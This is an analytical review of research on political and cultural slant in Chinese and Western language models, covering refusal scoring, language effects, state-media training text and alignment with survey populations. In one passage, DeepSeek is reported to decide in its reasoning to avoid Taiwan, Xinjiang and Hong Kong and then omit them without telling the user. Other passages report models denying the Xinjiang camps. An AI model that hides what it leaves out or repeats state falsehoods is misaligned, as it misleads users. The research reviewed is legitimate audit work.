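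Political filters rarely interfere with ordinary office work, but they can do so unexpectedly. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that models from Chinese providers gave only 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts to answer finance questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's own interface but answered all of them through another company's service, so refusal rates depend on how a model is accessed as well as on the model itself.

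### How to define a pro-China lean

Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, portrays the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or supports government authority on a question of principle. This standard, which he states openly, suits an American company checking whether a model will embarrass it, but is less suited to judging whether a model fits people in other regions.

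A model that agrees with an official Chinese position can simply be correct, as when it says that Beijing holds China's seat at the United Nations. A model's pro-China score rises when it supports government authority, for example by agreeing that a government should restrict certain kinds of speech. Many people in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, and some in Texas, hold that view whatever their opinion of China, so part of a high score could come from values shared outside China.

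This problem does not excuse false answers. A model that denies the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is wrong by any standard, and a Vietnamese user has as much reason to object as an American one. Scoring facts, opinions about the government and views about authority separately, instead of combining them into a single score, would show which of these causes a model's lean.

The treatment of refusals can change a score just as much. Vals AI's chart lets readers count a refusal as 0 or as +1, or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions, supports Beijing in 30 answers (+1 each) and criticises it in 10 (−1 each):

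| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | (30 − 10) ÷ 100 | 0.20 |
| Leave out | (30 − 10) ÷ 40 | 0.50 |
| Count as +1 | (60 + 30 − 10) ÷ 100 | 0.80 |

The same answers could make the model appear almost neutral or strongly pro-China, depending on how refusals are counted. This matters most for DeepSeek, which refuses more than its Chinese rivals. The answer format also matters. When Ozerov required a structured yes or no, models more often reasoned about which response the tester expected.

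Many of these studies also use one language model to grade another. In *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, the model rated least biased was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is closely related to the model that did the grading. But the test also found large differences among Chinese models, with Qwen3-32B scoring far lower for bias than MiniMax M2.7. Those differences are harder to attribute to bias in the grader toward related models.

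Another reason for caution is that Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it benefits if customers distrust Chinese models. As Jarvis AI points out, this does not refute the results, and Aleph Alpha has published its method and sample answers for others to check.

Other companies sell or publish altered versions of the models they criticise. In October 2026 Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's Chinese answers and released a version with the censorship removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company appeared to have repeated the measurements by 1 November.

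*Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the American company Nous Research retrained the same Qwen model "to reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories. A user in Nairobi who wants less of Beijing's framing may not want a Western model either. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean could still reappear.

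### Ratings of world leaders

Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek, Mistral, Grok and a version of GPT-4o to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on their handling of the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The leaders were Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping.

All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy positively overall and Putin, Trump and Xi negatively, except that DeepSeek rated Xi positively. It gave him positive ratings on domestic policy, international relations and the environment, but a slightly below neutral one on human rights. DeepSeek rated Xi and Putin higher than the other models did, yet it consistently rated Macron above Xi, which suggests that it was not built to flatter China's leader.

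Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have learned Western media's criticism of Xi's human rights record. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when they asked in Chinese, which also points to an influence from the training text. There were also signs of deliberate restriction. While working out its rating of Xi, DeepSeek routinely wrote that it should avoid sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, then left them out of the final answer, so a user who saw only the rating would not know what had been excluded.

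When a model rated a leader more highly, it also agreed more with falsehoods that glorified that leader. Falsehoods that attacked a leader had less effect, partly because models have safeguards against abusive content. DeepSeek blocked negative falsehoods about both Xi and Macron, so its restriction was not limited to China's leadership.

### Questions about other countries

CEIAS tested whether Chinese censorship matters to people who never ask about China. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin, through the reseller OpenRouter. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, human rights and the war in Ukraine.

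Claude graded each answer from 0 to 3. A relevant mention of China scored 0, and an unnecessary one scored 1. An answer scored 2 if material about China replaced much of the material about the country in question, and 3 if it barely addressed that country and resembled official rhetoric. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia, then praised China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party.

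The table shows how often answers on the ten most sensitive topics scored 2 or 3:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% |

The diversions depended more on the topic than on the country, and whether the country was China's friend or rival made little difference. In English, Kimi failed to answer properly 69 per cent of the time when asked about political opposition, compared with 19 per cent for DeepSeek. This problem did not arise with questions about cuisine, education and most economic subjects. Of the 551 answers that scored 2 or 3, about 68 per cent did not address the original question at all.

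Qwen's overall figure is low, but it did poorly on Taiwan. When asked in English about a country's policy towards Taiwan, it scored 2 or 3 in 86 per cent of cases, the worst result of the four. If that question was one of the ten, as its high failure rate suggests, Qwen averaged only about 6 per cent on the other nine. It also gave a politically slanted answer to 97.5 per cent of the questions about Taiwan itself, including the one about food. Qwen seems to handle most foreign politics normally but to follow a strict rule on Taiwan.

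CEIAS asked each question only once per model and language, and the companies behind OpenRouter may add their own system prompts. The scale also detects only Chinese framing, so a Western model that judged Kenya's elections entirely by American standards would score 0.

Aleph Alpha observed a milder version of the same behaviour. Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, according to Jarvis AI. But when the company asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model gave a fairly balanced description and then ended by defending China's approach to the internet. Such an answer could still be useful, unlike Kimi's reply about Australia.

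Prompting in Chinese does not always produce more official framing. In 2025 the China Media Project asked a version of Qwen3 whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk. The project asked the question three times each in English, Chinese and Danish. The answers in Chinese and Danish discussed the question from several angles and described how the state tries to manage opinion abroad. All three English answers repeated official claims about China's beneficial role in the world and attributed criticism to misinformation or smears.

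Alex Colville, who reported the test, suggests that the authorities may consider English speakers a priority audience for propaganda. Nine answers to one question are too few to support that explanation. Another possible explanation is that Alibaba's post-training included more examples of approved answers in English, which would affect Danish answers less. CEIAS found no general difference between English and Mandarin for Qwen, so this result may apply only to this question or version.

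The project later tried to learn what rules Qwen follows. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked about China's international reputation and made the model begin its reasoning with a line about remembering its fine-tuning. CEIAS reports that Qwen then listed rules such as keeping the answer positive and focusing on China's achievements. When asked about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, it listed rules requiring neutrality. Qwen may have invented the wording of these rules, since the opening line prompted it to produce some. The difference between countries is more informative because the same method was used for all of them.

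### Political slant in Western models

Research on Western models has focused on the left-right divide in domestic politics. David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, most of them Western, in a 2024 study that Pan and Xu cite. Most models gave left-of-centre answers. These tests usually require choosing between fixed options, so the lean may not carry over to free-text answers.

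*GermanPartiesQA* tested six commercial models on 418 statements from German voting advice tools, which match voters with parties by comparing their opinions. Each model had its own consistent pattern of agreement with the parties. The models were also poor at stating the parties' positions, particularly those of centrist parties. A voter could therefore get biased advice from a model, or wrong information even about a party it shows no bias for or against.

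Developers have begun to test for even-handedness, meaning equal treatment of opposing political requests. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to the same issue. The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested, compared the quality of the two replies and the model's willingness to give them. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The test concerns American politics, so a high score does not mean that a model is even-handed about elections in India or a border dispute in Africa.

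A left-liberal lean is different from loyalty to a government. In the ratings by Chang and colleagues, two American models gave Trump negative scores while he was president, and the French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very highly, contrary to the stated views of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports that chatbots criticise Western leaders more strongly than autocrats, possibly because newspapers in democracies publish more criticism of their own leaders for models to learn from.

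These results make it unlikely that Western models systematically flatter the leaders of their home countries. They provide less evidence about official framing, since a model could criticise Trump and still use the American government's terms for a war or a sanctioned group. Vals AI's questions concern China, and CEIAS looked only for Chinese rhetoric, so neither would detect this. An equivalent test would need questions on which the American government has a preferred account, and graders from several countries.

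Western models can also repeat the Chinese government's account. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, Mistral Medium denied that the camps exist or answered "no" in 69 of 70 replies. It did so in none of ten replies in French and English. American models did so in 2 of 138 replies. In Chinese, the newer Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute to the victims of Tiananmen and sometimes cited Chinese law as the reason.

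Mendès France is a commentator who ran his own test, and the comparison in French and English is small, but the difference between 69 of 70 and none of ten is too large to attribute to chance. *Model Audit* likewise found that nine recent commercial models, seven of them American, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Someone who writes in Chinese can therefore encounter Beijing's claims even in a model from a company that Chinese regulators don't supervise.

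## Whether the slant comes from the training text, the language or the developer

When an American model repeats the Chinese government's claims in Chinese, the most likely cause is the Chinese text it was trained on. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched training text for official articles, trained a model on such articles, and compared answers across languages.

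### Official articles in open training data

Waight and colleagues counted only state-coordinated media. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central authorities. They also used 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users approved news.

They compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million Chinese documents. They measured the overlap in five-word sequences between pairs of documents, again using cosine similarity, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One found signs of copying in 86 per cent and the other in 95 per cent.

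About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is 41 times as many as came from the Chinese Wikipedia site. The match rate was close to the average for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent for those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. For a model trained on this data, official text would therefore make up a much larger share of the material about a Party congress than of the material about football.

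Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites. Many of the matching documents combined several items, and some shared only standard political phrases with the official article, so a match does not mean that the whole document is an official article.

Companies do not publish the training data for their commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised official phrases. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

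Memorisation is a better explanation than official phrases being easier to guess. The researchers found that the openings of official phrases had more possible continuations in ordinary web text than the other openings did. However, a model can memorise a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government that wrote it.

### The experiment with three sets of text

To find out whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave copies of one model extra pretraining on different text. They chose Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. The copies learned from three sets of documents:

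- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- Chinese web pages of similar length, without pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media

All the copies then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a base model that had received the post-training but no extra pretraining. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction.

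The 80 per cent would be hard to interpret without those two sets. Extra Chinese text of any kind might make a model more favourable to China, for instance because Chinese writers are on average more positive about China than English-speaking writers are. The web pages show the size of that general effect. News might also have an effect, because it covers politics more often than most web pages do. The unscripted articles control for this, so the remaining difference probably comes from the scripting.

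That difference understates the total effect of state control, because Chinese newspapers write even their own articles under censorship. The matching was also approximate, with topics as broad as "local politics", so two matched articles could describe quite different events.

When asked "Is China an autocracy?", for example, the base model and the model trained on web pages both said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

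In a less clear example, the base model already answered that Chinese local elections were fair "to a certain extent". The model trained on web pages called them fair and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system. A flattering answer can therefore come from a small model's factual errors as well as from official text.

Unlike in commercial training, Llama saw the Chinese articles last, and models tend to be influenced more by text they saw recently. The researchers also used a training method that adjusts relatively few parameters. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not peculiar to one model. The effect became smaller when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so even general-purpose post-training can weaken what a model learned from official text.

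This experiment is the best evidence for the claim's first premise, that state-aligned text changes the values a model expresses, because the researchers changed only the training text. But all the questions were about countries, leaders and political institutions, not private life, and the extra training had much less effect on answers about countries other than China. The experiment shows that training on official articles can make a model praise the government those articles praise. It did not test whether such training also gives the model a moral outlook that people in Kenya or Indonesia might share.

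### Comparisons between languages

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on different text, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same effect. If Chinese official text shapes a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions. In a larger test judged by a language model, the figure for questions about China was 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written in Chinese about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

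These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers were always very slightly more favourable to Beijing in Chinese would score 100 per cent.

These findings also do not show what causes the slant. Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their country without any instruction from the state. A developer's post-training might work differently in Chinese, or the model might infer from the language what kind of answer the user wants. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, and they base their case on all six together.

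The last of the six studies covered 37 other countries. In each case, at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live in the country, as with Vietnamese, Turkish and Swedish, so the country's media probably supply much of the political text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more favourable in English.

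The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply make a model more positive about every government. The result is still a correlation. Countries with less press freedom also differ in wealth, public opinion and the amount of text they put online, and any of these could contribute.

If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for using Chinese models in such countries. The state-aligned text that most affects answers about Vietnam is Vietnamese, and American models are also trained on it, so a Vietnamese user would not need a Chinese model to get answers that agree with official Vietnamese opinion.

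### The replication on newer models

The GPT and Claude models in the Nature paper date from 2024 or earlier, so *Cross-National Audit*, by the same team, repeated several of the tests on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It again found the relationship with press freedom and more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were only slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Judges picked the Chinese answer as the more favourable one 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. According to *Model Audit*, the gap was small because the English answers were already strongly favourable to China. In English, the model described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's term, and the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just".

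A comparison between languages can therefore miss a model that is equally slanted in both. To correct for this, the team also compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* combines the two kinds of comparison using the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each of the 18 combinations of model and language has a strength, s, which determines how often its answer is the more favourable one:

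probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 to 1 against an average model, which means it would do so in about 98 per cent of comparisons. In the original paper, GPT-4o judged the answers of an older version, DeepSeek-R1, more favourable to China than its own for 99 per cent of the prompts.

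In DeepSeek's case, the developer seems to matter more than the prompt language. The replication leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5 per cent of V4 Pro's questions. Those may well be the most sensitive, and the results describe only what the model writes when it does answer. DeepSeek is also the only Chinese developer in the replication, so its models may not be typical of those from other Chinese developers.

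### Sixty issues in two languages

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the effects of language and model origin directly by varying both in the same test. They used two American models and two Chinese ones. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, then inserted them into ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese.

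Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text as entirely or mostly positive about the issue, neutral, mostly or entirely negative, or a refusal. Most texts were neutral. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Issues about China, English | Issues about China, Chinese | Issues about the US, English | Issues about the US, Chinese |
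|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, were more negative than positive about the Chinese issues. Every model was more favourable to China when used in Chinese, and GPT-4o-mini shifted nearly as far as DeepSeek. On these issues, the Chinese models were on average about 9 points more positive than the American ones in English and about 24 points more positive in Chinese.

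The scores are an imperfect measure of support for a country. The issues about China include cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which few writers would praise. The issues about the United States include closer cooperation between China and Russia against it, and a positive text about that is hardly pro-American.

Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and model origin with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions differ more. The average was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between origins, so language had the larger effect overall, but by less than a fifth. Language mattered most for Chinese issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance. Origin mattered more than language for several American issues, including economic policy and influence in Latin America.

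The researchers treat their results on origin as descriptive. Chinese and American companies use different training text and different post-training, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Official framing in descriptions of images

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western open-weight models that can interpret images. They asked about politically sensitive subjects, mostly using photographs, collected 21,708 answers, and recorded refusals separately from official framing. For example, one answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed national pride.

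The table shows how often the models used official framing:

| Model origin | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Western | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Chinese prompts multiplied the odds of official framing by about 3.7, after the researchers adjusted for each model's origin and the type of task. The odds rose by a similar factor for Chinese and Western models, but the Chinese models started from a higher rate, so Chinese prompts added more officially framed answers for them.

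The difference between Chinese and Western models is less certain. Claude Opus 4.7, the main judge, found official framing about 3.2 times as often in Chinese models as in Western ones, but GPT-5.5 and a panel of three human experts put the ratio at about 1.6. With only two Western models, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both automated judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates of official framing are probably higher.

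The gap between Chinese and Western models was 12.5 points for the most sensitive images but 3.2 points for the less sensitive ones. A general difference in ability or training text should have affected both groups more equally. Yang and colleagues therefore think deliberate alignment with official policy is a more likely cause, though they do not claim to have proved it.

The models seem to have relied more on what they had learned from text than on the images. When the researchers named a subject instead of showing a picture of it, official framing rose from 9.8 to 36.5 per cent. Even a black silhouette of the 1989 hunger strikers led to official framing in 9 of 54 answers, while silhouettes of a cat and a child never did.

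### Sixteen languages and general political topics

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) covers subjects that are not specific to China, including immigration, gender, democracy and climate change. The researchers asked 11 models from five countries, including China, to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sides and used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them.

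Language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in this neutral point, the choice of model for 12 per cent, and topic alone for the rest. No language moved the models towards the same side on every topic. For example, a language that moved them towards one side on democracy could move them towards the other on immigration.

These percentages leave out the variation among the ten differently worded requests within each combination, which made up about 88 per cent of the total. Language therefore explained roughly 7 per cent of the total variation, and the model between 1 and 2 per cent. Rewording a question may change the answer more than switching to another model.

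The method may also hide some differences between models. Each model writes its own arguments for and against, so a model whose arguments all leaned towards the government could still place its neutral passages halfway between them. All the models also received the same translated phrases, so part of the language pattern they share could come from the translation.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether the differences in answers between languages followed known differences in cultural values, and found no match beyond chance. This counts against the idea that asking in a user's language brings out the values of its speakers.

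### Why the studies rank the effects differently

Pan and Xu found the opposite order in their study of Chinese political questions, with a much larger difference between Chinese and American models than between languages. One reason is that they concentrated on refusals. In Yang and colleagues' image study, Chinese prompts made official framing nearly three times as common but refusals slightly less common (3.4 per cent, against 4.9 per cent in English). If they had counted only refusals, they would have found a small language effect in the opposite direction.

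A refusal usually follows from a rule about a subject, which the developer can train the model to apply in every language. Framing depends more on the phrases the model has learned for the subject, which differ between languages. This would explain why a model's origin matters more for refusals and language matters more for framing, although no study has tested this explanation directly.

The age of the models also matters. Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, when refusals were common. Yang and colleagues tested four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models for images and found that official framing rose from 4.8 to 33.0 per cent of answers, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 per cent. The newest model was somewhat larger and had a different design, so changes in post-training may not explain the whole trend.

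Lim and Röttger found that language mattered most for issues about China, yet Pan and Xu asked only about China and found that origin mattered most. The type of request may explain the difference. A Chinese company has a clear reason to block the answer to a direct question about a banned dissident, but not a report on China's technology policy, so the model can draw on the views and phrases it has learned in the prompt language to write the report.

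The choice of models can also determine whether origin or language appears to matter more. Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is favourable to China in both languages, would make origin look more important. GPT-4o-mini would make language look more important, because its answers about China change so much with the language. Two or four models from each country are too few to show reliably which effect is larger in general.

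### What reaches users who write in other languages

The cause of the slant matters more than its average size to someone who uses neither Chinese nor a Western model. The Llama experiment suggests that a slant learned from Chinese text weakens in most other languages. After the model was trained on scripted articles in Simplified Chinese, its answers changed most in that script, followed by Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The effect was weaker in Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish. Waight and colleagues link this pattern to shared tokens, the pieces of text a model processes as units. Japanese shares many written characters with Chinese, while Spanish shares almost none.

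On this evidence, Chinese official text would have little effect on the answers a student in Lima reads in Spanish. Most of the training text for those answers would come from Spanish and Latin American writers, whichever company built the model. English answers did change somewhat, so the student might notice more of an effect in English.

A slant added in post-training could appear more widely, because a developer can teach a model the same position in many languages and the slant remains in downloaded copies. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers are consistent with this. Other Chinese models had milder results in English. Those in the image study used official framing in 7.1 per cent of answers, and the two in Lim and Röttger's study were more critical of China than favourable. Neither study used any language except English and Chinese, so it is still unknown how much of the slant appears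 in Swahili or Indonesian.

Both possibilities weaken the claim that state-aligned text makes Chinese models suit other regions. If the slant comes from Chinese text, people who write in other languages see little of it. If it comes from post-training, they can see it too, but the text is not the cause. A slant from post-training would also consist mainly of approved positions on subjects such as Taiwan and the Communist Party, rather than views on marriage or religion.

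## How close the models are to populations outside China and the United States

The claim's third premise is that people in other regions hold values closer to those in Chinese models than to those in Western ones. Even if a Chinese model matched Chinese respondents perfectly, it would suit Nigerians, Egyptians or Brazilians only if their values were close to those of people in China. Surveys can test that without a language model.

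### Distances between populations

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured cultural distance with a formula that biologists use for genetic differences. They applied it to the answers of about 170,000 people in 80 countries, which the WVS collected between 2005 and 2014. For each question:

distance = (D − d) ÷ D

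The distance between two populations on a question is (D − d)/D, where D is the chance that two people drawn at random from both populations combined give different answers, and d is the same chance for two people from one population. Suppose two-thirds of one country and one-third of another answer yes. Two people from the combined population disagree 50 per cent of the time, and two from the same country about 44 per cent of the time, so the distance is about 0.11. Identical populations score 0, and populations that are each unanimous but opposed score 1. The researchers averaged the distance over all the questions.

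| Population | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| South Africa | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.167 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

The distance between the United States and China is 0.150, which is smaller than China's distance from Brazil, Egypt or Nigeria. A model that answered exactly like Chinese respondents would therefore be closer to Americans than to people in those three countries.

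Of the 78 other societies in the comparison, 61 were closer to the United States, 14 were closer to China and three were equally far from both. Every Latin American country and most African countries were closer to the United States. The 14 closer to China include Vietnam, Thailand, South Korea, Iran and Egypt, as well as Jordan and Turkey, where the difference was negligible. If Chinese models matched Chinese people, the premise would therefore have some support in parts of Asia. Egypt is a weaker case because it is far from both countries and only somewhat closer to China.

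A single figure for each country leaves out variation by region and subject. India's regions differ from one another by 0.11 on average, about as much as India as a whole differs from China or the United States. Each country's figure also combines many subjects, so Nigerians could be far from Chinese people overall and still agree with them about respect for parents, for example.

*Machine Learning Culture* used a different method on the WVS round of 2010 to 2014. The researchers trained programs to identify which of two countries a person came from by their answers, and treated higher accuracy as greater distance. The programs were right 97.8 per cent of the time on average when one of the countries was China, and 95.5 per cent when one was the United States. Hong Kong and Taiwan were among the societies closest to China, but so were Spain and Sweden. Malaysia, Ghana, Qatar and Haiti were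 among the farthest. Distances from China correlate only moderately between the two methods (0.63), and the results for India differ, with *Machine Learning Culture* placing it among the countries farthest from the United States, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one country's figure.

Religion accounts for some of the distance between China and much of the developing world. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' WVS answers on religious belief with the world average. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were well above the average, while China, Canada and Britain were well below it. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that many African and South Asian societies are towards the traditional end of the WVS map. A model with typically Chinese views on religion would match these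 societies poorly.

### DeepSeek and world opinion

Chinese models do not match Chinese respondents closely, so their fit with other populations has to be tested separately. Liu and colleagues compared eight models with World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries and regions, using a score based on the Wasserstein distance. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, followed by Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. Its six poorest matches were Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), which scored lowest, and Libya, Bangladesh, Jordan and China. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern.

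DeepSeek scored well for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia largely because opinions in these countries are close to the world average. The average of all countries' answers matched all three even better than DeepSeek did, so the high score for Chile does not mean that DeepSeek has absorbed Chilean values. Compared with that average, DeepSeek matched the United States about equally well and some other developed countries better, but it matched most countries worse, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

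Liu and colleagues also compared the populations at the two ends of DeepSeek's ranking. Jordan, Libya and Egypt were close to each other, but China, Bangladesh and Myanmar were each far from the rest. Moving DeepSeek closer to Chinese opinion is therefore unlikely to bring it much closer to opinion in Egypt or Bangladesh.

The Chinese models did not even have an advantage in China. The table shows how well three models matched Chinese respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

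| Prompt | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.835 |
| Chinese | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| English, Chinese persona | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.895 |
| Chinese, Chinese persona | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.898 |

GPT-5 was the newest model in the test and may contain more information about public opinion everywhere, which would help it estimate the percentages for each answer. If so, a user who wants answers typical of a country would do better to pick a more capable model and name the country in the prompt than to pick one by its origin.

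### Claude, Qwen and the regions of the world

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, broke down the results by region, which allows a more direct comparison between a Chinese model and Western ones. They used the Wellcome Global Monitor, a 2018 survey of more than 140 countries about science and health, with questions such as how much people trust doctors and nurses. The models received no information about the respondents. The scores again rise with similarity, here up to 100:

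| Region | Claude 3.5 | Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 83.2 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| Northern America | 83.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Middle East | 91.1 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| South Asia | 84.2 | 88.9 | 87.0 |
| Southeast Asia | 82.1 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Western Africa | 90.7 | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| Central Africa | 85.5 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| South America | 88.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 |

The results for Africa and South America are the opposite of what the claim predicts. Of the five models tested, Claude was the closest to every region on both continents, while Qwen was the closest to Northern America and Western Europe. Qwen scored two or three points higher than Claude for South and Southeast Asia, but the French model Mistral scored higher than both. Claude's own highest scores were for Southern and Eastern Europe, so it isn't aligned with Africa or South America in particular.

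These numbers are not enough to rank the models in general. The researchers had only four to six examples for each group, and trust in doctors is a small part of anyone's values. The order also depends on the questionnaire, so a company could probably choose one that makes its model look like the best fit for Africa. On 40 questions from the WVS, OLMo 2, a small American model that had come last of the five on the science survey, came first with 86.6, while Claude scored 75.2 and Qwen 73.9.

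### Differences within Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared newer models with respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which has detailed information about 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions in English, 20 times each. They took each model's most common answer to each question and measured how close its answers were to each person's, on a scale where 1 means that every answer was the same.

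DeepSeek V3 and V4 both scored 0.61, slightly above the two GPT models (0.58 and 0.59) and below the three Claude models (0.70 to 0.75). Part of Claude's lead may come from caution, since Claude Opus 4.7 tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

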